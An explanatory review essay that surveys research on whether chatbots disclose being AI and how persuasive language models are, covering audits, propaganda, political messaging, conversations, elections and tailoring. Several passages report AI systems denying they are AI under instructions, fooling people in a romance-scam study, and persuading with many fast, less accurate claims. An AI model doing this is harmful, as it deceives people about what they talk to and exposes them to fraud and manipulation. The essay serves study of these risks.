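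In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether they were human, using 20 different wordings. They distinguish identity from role. A companion chatbot may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" as part of its role, but "Are you a human?" has only one true answer. As plain assistants, most of the six text models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. Giving them a simple persona, such as a name, sex and age, cut the disclosure rate to under 50% for most of them. Instructions to hide being an AI cut it to under 1.5% for all six. Adding a contrary instruction to always disclose when asked raised the rate again, but to less than 25%.

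The UK's AI Security Institute, where Gausen and Wallbridge work, also released *REALITYTEST* (2026), an audit that starts from the questions ordinary people ask. The researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries the end of an ambiguous conversation and asked how they would reply, in writing or speech, to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked outright in only 31% of the replies. In others, they asked whether their conversation partner was married or suggested a video call.

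The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, with no instruction about whether to disclose that it was an AI. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. Models from the same company could differ widely. GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 86%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% versus 18% in text, and 37% versus 10% in speech). Models also disclosed less when they played scammers and other deceivers than when they played service agents, so disclosure was less common where it could help protect people from fraud.

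| Audit | What the model was playing | What people or researchers asked | How often it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diep | AI assistant or no persona | Where its expertise comes from | Over 99% |
| Diep | One of four professionals | Where its expertise comes from | 36.2% |
| Gausen and colleagues | Plain assistant | Whether it is an AI, in 20 set wordings | Near 100% for most text models |
| Gausen and colleagues | Invented person | The same | Under 50% for most text models |
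| Gausen and colleagues | Invented person, told to hide being an AI | The same | Under 1.5% for all text models |
| *REALITYTEST* | Service agent, companion or deceiver | Whether it is an AI, in real people's words | 8–92% in text, 10–57% in speech |
| *REALITYTEST* | The same roles, told to hide being an AI (six best models only) | The same | 3–27% |

These rates are compatible because they measure disclosure under different conditions. GPT-4o was tested in both of the Institute's audits. As a plain assistant, it presumably disclosed that it was an AI nearly every time, since Gausen and colleagues name only one exception, a model called EVI. It disclosed 13% of the time when it was playing a role and the question was in a stranger's words.

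The audits also differ in what they count as disclosure. Diep counts any acknowledgement, even an indirect one in an answer that otherwise stays in character. The other two count only an explicit statement, so a model that dodges the question fails. Diep's models faced the least direct questions and the most generous marking, and it is hard to say which affected the results more. The audits even disagree on whether models disclose more often by voice or in text. GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice in *Disclosure by Design*, where synthetic voices read out the set questions. In *REALITYTEST*, where people recorded their own, all four models tested in both forms disclosed less often in speech.

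The rows where the model was instructed to hide that it was an AI are the most relevant to what a campaign could do, because an operator would give that instruction. The audits roughly agree in those rows.

A persona might still wear off in a long conversation. In Diep's audit, the neurosurgeon persona disclosed that it was an AI in 3.8% of first answers and in about 31% of answers to the three follow-up questions. But those questions were about reasoning and limitations, and may have invited the admission. *REALITYTEST* is more informative here, because the researchers asked about identity after 0, 5, 10 or 20 turns. Disclosure went up in some conversations and down in others, and knowing the model was not enough to predict which. A short test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model would disclose in a long conversation.

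### A week of texting with a hidden AI

An audit can show that a model will deny being an AI, but not whether people believe the denial. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested belief and trust together in the context of romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers befriend someone online for weeks or months and then steer them into a fake investment.

The researchers told participants that they would text with two people for seven days, as part of a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a trained human, and the other was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. Both followed the same general plan for winning trust, and all the chats were platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants learned the truth afterwards.

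Participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% for the human. Some had moments of doubt, including one who asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its replies, but believed its answer that it was typing between work projects.

Only 22 of the 32 people who enrolled completed the study, and most of them were from a university community. The percentages represent about ten people who agreed to the AI's request and about four who agreed to the human's. Because the same 22 people received both requests, the strength of this evidence depends on how many agreed to both. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and p = 0.18 if none of them did.

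The two partners also differed in ways besides one being human and the other an AI. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who texted as part of their workday, and they lacked the practice and desperation of real scam workers. Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. The AI may have won by always being available and showing interest, which would help a scammer but doesn't make it a better liar. Because participants had to text each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, the experiment can't show how many people would have answered a stranger's first message.

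When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because oddities that participants had explained away now made sense. It could also mean that more participants had suspected something than had said so, and that their suspicions had not stopped them from trusting the AI.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, many of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to write the messages. All 34 of those interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. They routinely used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Nobody described a model running the whole friendship alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Models were cheaper in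 Musser's estimates for influence campaigns because those estimates assumed human writers who earn wages.

### Does it matter if people know?

Recognizing that Marta is an AI would protect Ben only if he gives less weight to arguments from machines. The cleanest test would show everyone the same text, tell a random half that an AI wrote it and the rest that a person did, and compare how much each group's opinions changed.

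In *A moral Turing test*, a study that Google DeepMind lists among its publications, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% accurate. They agreed less with justifications that they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them.

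Participants' beliefs about who wrote the arguments were not assigned at random, so the apparent penalty for machine authorship may have another cause. People who dislike an argument may conclude that a machine wrote it. Participants also tended to reject arguments that weighed costs against benefits, perhaps because they expected an AI to reason like that. The same phrase could then lead them both to disagree and to guess that an AI wrote the argument.

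*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* and *Just the Facts* both randomised whether people were warned that a chatbot was meant to persuade them. The warning weakened persuasion in the first study but made no detectable difference in the second. Both warnings revealed the chatbot's aim, though, whereas Ben would be learning what he was talking to.

A model might also persuade more when people know it is an AI. Tomaino has found that people argue back less with an AI than with a person. People who raise fewer objections may be easier to persuade, or they may have stopped paying attention, and we can't tell which by counting objections.

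Being exposed as a fake could hurt a campaign more than any label would. People who see a label on an honest chatbot learn only that a machine wrote the words. If Ben finds out about Marta, he also learns that somebody invented her thirty years on the trams to influence him. Labelling experiments don't test the effect of that discovery.

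## Testing written arguments

Most of what an influence campaign publishes is static messages, such as posts, comments and articles, rather than chats like Ben's with Marta.

The hard part of testing a model's written arguments is comparing them fairly with a person's. The model can win without being the better writer if its text is twice as long, makes a more modest claim, or was picked from twenty drafts while the person wrote only one. Readers of a study therefore need to know who wrote the texts, how long they were, whether they argued for exactly the same thing, and whether anyone chose or edited the model's output.

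### GPT-3 against real propaganda

The most realistic human-written text to compare with a model's comes from an actual campaign. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used six English-language articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each of the six topics. At this stage, the researchers discarded model articles only if they were much shorter or longer than the originals, which ran from 151 to 308 words.

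Each of 8,221 US adults read articles on two of the topics in December 2021. They also gave their views on the other four topics without reading about them, and those answers served as the control.

| What people had read on the topic | Share agreeing with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
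| GPT-3's articles, written from a better prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles from the better prompt, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

The articles GPT-3 wrote without human help had about five-sixths of the original propaganda's effect (19.1 percentage points against 23.0). Much of the shortfall came from a few weak articles. When a person read all 18 and removed the two that never made the intended claim, the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant. Improving the prompt, as a fluent English speaker might, had a similar result.

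The 52.7% figure is less reliable because the researchers chose the best article on each topic using the same survey answers they then reported, whereas a propagandist has to choose before publishing. The highest of three scores also partly reflects luck. If readers were divided evenly among the articles, about 390 people saw each one, and chance alone would put the highest-scoring of three equally good articles about 2 percentage points above their average. The originals didn't get this boost because there was only one per topic.

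The better prompt also contained the researchers' summary of the claim, the same sentence that participants later rated. The propagandists had never seen that sentence, and some of their articles made several points. To address a version of this objection, Goldstein and colleagues also asked whether the articles seemed trustworthy and well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on both, but only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy, and such ratings don't measure persuasion. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as this propaganda, and weaker evidence that GPT-3 with human help could be more persuasive.

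### Messages about familiar policies

A year later, similar models had far smaller effects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a text. Compared with neutral texts on subjects such as the history of skiing, messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support by 3.6 points for a public smoking ban, 1.8 for a ban on assault weapons and 3.2 across four other policies.

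Differences in the writing probably explain little of the gap between 19 points and 2 or 3. The 19 points are a share of people, while the 2 or 3 are a distance on a scale. The topics also differed. Few Americans were likely to have a firm view on Saudi money for the border wall, but most had been hearing arguments about gun control for years.

Bai and colleagues compared the models with ordinary people who already supported the policy, and offered $100 to the person who wrote the most persuasive message. These people's messages raised support by 3.4 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 for the weapons ban, not significantly different from the models' results. The models wrote more, although everyone had the same target length. On the smoking ban, GPT-3 averaged 189 words and people 158; on the weapons ban, GPT-3.5 averaged 285 and people 242. Because writers may not produce the length researchers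 request, the actual length is the one to check. A review by Hölbling and colleagues lists both experiments as using texts of under 200 words, but the averages for the weapons ban were higher than that.

This study also tested selection more fairly. For each of the two bans, another 300 people read five of the model's messages apiece and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. The chosen messages raised support by 5.0 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 for the weapons ban. Across the two experiments, they raised support by 0.9 points more than unselected messages did, with an interval from just below zero to 1.9. These people chose without knowing how readers would react, so their small and uncertain gain is a better guide than the 52.7% to what an amateur editor adds.

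All the messages backed policies that are more popular on the left. In the first two experiments, the models' effect was about 5 points smaller among strong Republicans than among strong Democrats, so a different mix of participants would have changed the average effect.

### Do larger models write better arguments?

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether newer models are more persuasive. Five Claude models and a group of ordinary people wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, mostly on subjects where few people have fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. The study had 3,832 participants. Among both the compact and the more powerful models, each generation was more persuasive than the one before, and the newest model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human writers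 in persuasiveness. Anthropic concluded that models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable.

But a new generation of models usually differs from the last in training as well as size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of size in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They gave the same further training in following instructions to 22 open-weight models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They added Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, whose sizes are secret, and assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US political issues, 720 in all. In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults read one message or none and then rated their support for a policy from 0 to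 100. A small group read human-written messages that earlier research had already found persuasive, which are a higher standard than untested messages by amateurs.

A model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved readers 5.8 percentage points. Larger models did better, but each further gain required a much bigger increase in size:

extra effect = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Growing from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 would take 700 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues titled an earlier version of the paper *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024).

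The published version tries other curves, and the one that fits best flattens even sooner. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion about 1.25 points more. This forecast is less certain than the finding it is based on, because several curves fit the tested sizes almost equally well and diverge only at larger sizes. One of the others would allow a gain of perhaps 5 points.

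Basic writing ability may explain why size stops making models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point each for being readable, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no persuasive effect, while those close to 3 did, and the largest models already had full marks. Message length, reading level, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the three-point score, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. This suggests that small models fail because they ramble or argue for the wrong thing, and that a model gains little from being bigger once it can reliably write a coherent case for its assigned side.

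That explanation fits GPT-3's propaganda, where removing two articles that missed the point closed about half the gap with the originals. It is still tentative, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and something else that improves along with coherence could explain the result. A three-point checklist also can't distinguish a competent argument from a brilliant one, so arguments that get full marks could still have room for improvement.

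Anthropic's data conflict with this less than its conclusion does, because a steady rise across five models could also be the early part of a flattening curve. In the larger experiment, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model less than a fortieth of Opus's assumed size.

### Does the ceiling still hold?

Hackenburg and colleagues limited their prediction to single political messages from models with no persuasion training and no information about the reader. Most later studies have changed one of those conditions.

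*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that, in an experiment with 835 participants, further training on persuasive writing made an 8-billion-parameter model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations without increasing its size. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which is odd because GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models in the 2024 experiment. But each group had only about 167 people, so the study could have missed a real effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Its texts were also tailored to their readers, which makes the two experiments harder to compare.

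Advertising provides a much larger test of training. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Meta tool that suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. For ten weeks in 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers one of two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. One version had been trained to imitate sample ads, and the other, AdLlama, had also been trained on which wordings had attracted more clicks. About 3.3% of ad views led to a click with AdLlama, compared with about 3.1% with the other version, a relative increase of 6.7%.

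Better wording may not explain all of that. Advertisers decided which suggestions to use and could edit them. Those with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which gave Facebook's delivery system more wordings to choose from. Both groups had an AI tool, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with people, and it measured clicks rather than changes in opinion.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared human-made ads with ads by older and newer models. In the first experiment, one-line phone ads by GPT-3.5 tied with human-written ones, receiving 51.1% of 400 people's choices. In the second, 800 people saw a human-made ad beside an AI-made ad with text by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 4, and 59.1% preferred the AI-made ad.

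The newer models may not explain the better result, because almost everything else had changed as well. The second experiment used complete ads with different pictures, and participants often mentioned the pictures when explaining their choice. One of the researchers had also picked the AI ads from the three models' output. Meguellati and colleagues call this a conservative test because that researcher had no advertising training, but using the output unselected would have been more conservative. There were only four pairs of ads, one for each type of appeal, and the pair built on scarcity came out nearly even. Four AI ads are weak evidence for a claim about AI advertising in general, even though eight hundred participants are enough to show convincingly that people prefer a particular ad. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes a better way to choose ads. For a field test of 2,000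 ads made by human–AI and human–human teams, the researchers sampled evenly across the range from ads that people expected to do badly to ads they expected to do well.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that recent models outperform real campaign ads, which older models had only matched. But it builds on a method for testing chatbots, and conversations tend to persuade more than single texts do.

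None of these studies varied size while holding training constant, so none overturns the finding about size, which may well still be true. But the finding rests on models from 2024 or earlier, and the single-text studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled include nothing newer than GPT-4. It also doesn't limit how persuasive a model's writing can become, since training appears to have improved two small models without making them bigger.

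### From one text to thousands

A single-text experiment estimates a text's effect on the people who read it. Suppose a post about the tram raises support by 3 points among its readers, and 2% of the town reads it. Average support in the town then rises by 0.06 points. Every result in this section has to be multiplied by the share of people who read the text to estimate its effect on a whole population, but an experiment that shows everyone the text can't measure that share.

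A campaign can also reach the same person repeatedly. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that their estimates may therefore be too low, since a model can tell one story in many articles that seem to come from different people. That is plausible, but the fifth article may add little if the first has already supplied the information, and in real life opponents reply. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to read one, five or twenty texts.

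Volume has other effects that a test on a fixed topic does not measure. *Generative propaganda* examined a real propaganda site that published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI. Higher volume also makes quality control harder. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make their intended point. At that rate, a thousand unread articles would include about 110 failures, though newer models should do better.

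Thousands of texts from one model may also resemble each other. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models edited people's essays about self-driving cars, the essays became more alike and more favourable to the cars. The proportion of people whose essays took no side was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on a model to write them than among those who wrote without one. Those writers were not running a campaign, where an operator can tell the model which side to take. But if forty invented shopkeepers all make the same case in the same way, Ben may notice after the third or fourth. An experiment in which each person reads only one post would miss this repetition, and all forty posts would score well.

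## Testing persuasion in conversation

In a conversation, a person can tell the model why they reject its argument, for example because a proposed tram costs too much, and the model can answer that objection. Someone who publishes forty versions of the same argument never finds out why a reader rejects it.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments on such conversations, run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue, explained their view in writing, and then talked for two to ten turns with a model that argued for a set position. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions to estimate how much each contributed to persuasion. Conversations shifted participants' views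 by an average of 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group.

### What does conversation add?

Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved readers 6.1 pp, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp more than that. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 pp and the conversation added 3.60 pp. (The paper describes GPT-4o's gain as 41%, which doesn't match its own figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

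Being able to reply explains only part of these gains. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read, so the model could also make many more points. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a single message also achieved most of what a dialogue did. To isolate the effect of the back-and-forth, researchers would have to compare the chat with a static text of the same length that makes the same arguments.

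Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were "not clearly more persuasive" than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues think their own result settles the question, and point out that the studies that disagree were smaller. The two findings may not conflict, because a small study can easily miss a gain of 3 points.

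### Size, and two versions of GPT-4o

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of computing that went into its initial training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Across 17 models without any persuasion training, covering more than a ten-thousandfold range, they found that

extra effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing ÷ old computing)

Ten times the computing adds 1.59 percentage points (interval 1.07 to 2.13), and a hundred times adds about 3.2 points. The cleanest evidence comes from the open models, because they all received the same training in ordinary conversation. Among them, a tenfold increase added 1.83 points.

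The gains from model size had levelled off for static messages, but in conversations a curve that allowed for levelling off predicted the results no better than a straight line. Perhaps a weak model has more chances to become incoherent in a conversation, so increasing size keeps helping for longer.

Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.32 pp per tenfold increase. The interval for this estimate runs from −1.18 to 1.85, so size could still matter for these models, but a direct test showed that it mattered less than for the uniformly trained ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.76 pp, was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.51 pp) and Grok-3 (9.05 pp), although outside estimates put both at several times its size.

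The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two are thought to be equally large, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training. If they are right, OpenAI's changes over seven months increased persuasion slightly more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing. Outsiders can't see exactly what OpenAI changed, so this comparison is less controlled than the one among open models. Still, a study that reports a result for "GPT-4o" without the exact version omits a detail that can matter more than most of the factors researchers deliberately vary.

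### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Their more successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. When Ben complains about the cost of the tram, the persuading model drafts at least twelve replies, and he sees only the one the reward model scores highest.

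For two open Llama models from Meta, one small and one very large, this added 2.32 pp to an effect of 7.3 pp. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues added only 0.26 pp, which was not statistically significant. Possibly, some of those dialogues succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so copying them would teach a model little.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, so the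 experiment doesn't show how well a small model would do with a small reward model and less data.

The companies' own models gained much less from this method, an average of 0.63 percentage points on top of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts are similar, which leaves the reward model little to choose between.

### Telling a model to give information

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or try "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing.

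Conversations moved people 10.60 percentage points when the model was instructed to give information, compared with 8.34 under the simplest instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction. Both techniques come from research on human persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they may fail only when an AI uses them, for example because people don't expect a machine to empathise.

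The researchers attribute the persuasive effect of information to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts for 198 messages agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to give information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

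The researchers then compared the average number of claims under each instruction with people's average opinion afterwards. The correlation was 0.76 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99) in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues and 0.77 (0.09 to 0.99) in the version in *Science*.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.76 would mean that claim density accounts for 58% of the differences in persuasion between instructions, but the interval runs from under 1% to 98%. It is this wide largely because the study compared only eight instructions, even though thousands of people took part. The result supports the claim that instructions which produce more claims tend to persuade more, but it can't show that claims are the main reason.

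The researchers estimated the slope much more precisely, at 0.30 pp per additional claim (0.23 to 0.38). The reward model made the Llama models produce 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 pp it added, so the reward model was probably selecting for something besides the number of claims. Across all conditions in the three experiments, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among the companies' own models.

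Even a perfect correlation would not establish the cause. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the claims the models made, and an instruction to give facts could also make a model's replies longer, more confident or more relevant.

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that the results are good news. If models persuade with evidence rather than psychological tricks, they work as any person making a case does, and people will stop trusting them if the evidence turns out to be bad. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a model can find secret words that override a person's judgment. But claim density measures how much evidence a model offers, not how good it is. If a conversation with 25 claims lasts the average nine minutes, the person hears a new claim about every 20 seconds and can check hardly any of them. It is hard to call this rational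 persuasion, especially since the most persuasive conditions in these experiments also tended to be the least accurate.

Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive the best combination of model, training, instructions and tailoring could be, although tailoring added less than half a percentage point. They used one part of the data to predict which conditions would persuade best and measured the effect in another part. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the effect was 15.9 percentage points. It was 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start, whose views could therefore shift further.

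### Elections in three countries

Most people have thought more about whom they want as president than about any one of 707 policy positions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could also change preferences between candidates. They randomly assigned Americans to talk to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other). In Massachusetts, participants discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs instead of the candidates.

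| Experiment | People compared | Gap between the two opposing AIs | Gap when the AIs avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested |
| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 766 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 points |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 523 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 points |
| Massachusetts, people without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) | Not tested |

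Each of these gaps is the distance between people whom two AIs had pushed in opposite directions, so it is about twice the effect of a single AI. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved people about 5 points from where they had started. This 5-point effect, rather than the 10-point gap, is the figure to compare with the 9.4 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

In the US, the AIs were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening support among people who already agreed. Czarnek told Science in Poland that when the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump AI moved potential Harris voters by 2.3. Conversations about the candidates' policies were also more persuasive than those about their character. The gap between the two AIs was about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for character.

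The American effect was small probably because people's views were already settled. Their preference before the conversation, together with the AI's side and the topic, accounted for 94% of the variation in their preference afterwards, compared with 79% in similar calculations for Canada and Poland. The ballot measure result supports this explanation, since Americans changed their views a lot on a question that few of them were likely to have debated for years.

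Lin and colleagues also tested the role of information more directly. In Canada and Poland, they told some of the AIs not to use facts, and the gap between the opposing AIs shrank by more than half. Without facts, the AI arguing for Karol Nawrocki even moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards his rival. But the instruction also ruled out counterevidence, critical thinking and any reasoned argument. The result therefore shows that an AI is less persuasive when it isn't allowed to reason, but it doesn't show that each additional fact helps.

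David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from video ads. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Both comparisons rely on ads that other researchers tested on different people in different elections. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas the targets of a deceptive campaign would not know this.

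### Seven models compared

Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le compared chatbots with a campaign ad in one experiment. Their paper, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, covers 19,145 Americans and seven models that were among the most advanced of 2025. The chatbots argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers counted how many people ended up on the chatbot's side, so the percentage points in their results refer to shares of people.

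In August 2025, chatbots arguing for the tuition policy raised support by 20.3 pp on average, and a video ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 pp. On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed viewers a blank page instead of the ad, so the researchers substituted an adjusted estimate from an earlier study, which gave 5.9 pp for the ad and 13.6 pp for the chatbots. These results show that a chat persuades more than an ad when people sit through them. The chats were much longer, with a median of seven turns, so a campaign would also have to consider whether people are more willing to sit through a chat or an ad.

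The chatbots also differed from one another. In November, the researchers tested four models on people who disagreed with whatever position the chatbot took. They gave half of the chatbots the information instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, and simply told the other half to persuade.

| Model | Both instructions together | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
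| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that Claude is the most persuasive, Grok is the least, and GPT and Gemini are in between. The August results were similar, with Claude Sonnet 4 ahead on both issues, although Grok 4 did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage. The top and bottom of the ranking are more certain than the middle. On the minimum wage in November, where the estimates are most precise, Claude's lead of 6.0 percentage points over Grok is well beyond chance, but its lead of 2.2 points over GPT-5 is not.

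The ranking also depends on averaging each model's results across the two instructions. Someone who wanted to persuade people would presumably try both and keep the better one, so for judging risk, each model's best result matters more than its average. GPT-5 and Claude tie on that measure, because GPT-5 did as well with the plain instruction as Claude did with its better one.

The information instruction had no overall advantage in either experiment, contrary to what Hackenburg and colleagues had found. The drop for GPT is the best-supported part of this result because it also appeared in August, when GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 pp to 12.7 pp. The benefit for Claude and Grok is less certain, since both gained less than 1 pp in August. A permanent trait of OpenAI's models can't explain the disagreement, because GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had been most persuasive with this instruction.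 An instruction that makes one version more persuasive may make the next one less persuasive, so a safety test that uses a single instruction could seriously underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

Refusals don't explain the ranking. In August every chatbot carried out its task, and in November the researchers found one exception, a conversation in which Claude presented both sides.

To look for other causes, Chen, Kalla and Le used GPT-5 mini to identify possible differences between more and less persuasive conversations. They then used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations on the ten resulting strategies. Opinions changed most in conversations where the model suggested a concrete action, such as contacting a representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. Opinions changed less when the model challenged the person. Citing sources and numbers made almost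 no difference, which is consistent with the failure of the information instruction but hard to reconcile with the findings on claim density.

These are associations, and cause could run the other way. A model may suggest that Ben email the council because he is already being persuaded, and may rebut him because he isn't. The associations also hardly changed when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and instruction. They therefore help describe why some chats with Claude go better than others, but do little to explain why Claude does better than Grok. Post-training is the most likely reason for that difference, given how much the results for two versions of GPT-4o differed. Confirming this would require models that differ only in post-training, and only the developers of commercial models have such versions of them.

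## Testing arguments tailored to one recipient

A chatbot learns about Ben as he talks. An operator could also tell it in advance, for example, that he is 58, votes for the left and cycles to work, so that it can tailor its case for the tram to him from the first sentence. People worried about such tailoring long before language models could do it. In the 2016 US election, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica targeted political ads using Facebook data on 50 million voters. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) divides the job into working out what someone is like and writing a message to suit them. Software could already do much of the first part, but people had to write the messages until language models could do it.

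### Right facts, wrong facts and no facts

To measure what tailoring adds, researchers need to have the same model argue the same position on the same issue, and give it facts about the recipient for only a random half of the participants. Some of the most quoted results come from other comparisons, such as a model's tailored arguments against a human's, or a message written for the reader against one written for someone else.

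A third group, which receives messages based on the wrong facts, is also useful. If the tailored message moves Ben more than the generic one, the facts about him may have helped, or the model may simply have written more concretely with a 58-year-old cyclist in mind, in a way that would work on anyone. If a message written for a young driver moves Ben just as much, matching the message to him made no difference. The third group also shows how much persuasive effect an operator loses when its data are wrong. The generic group is still needed, because if right facts beat wrong ones, the wrong message may just have put people off.

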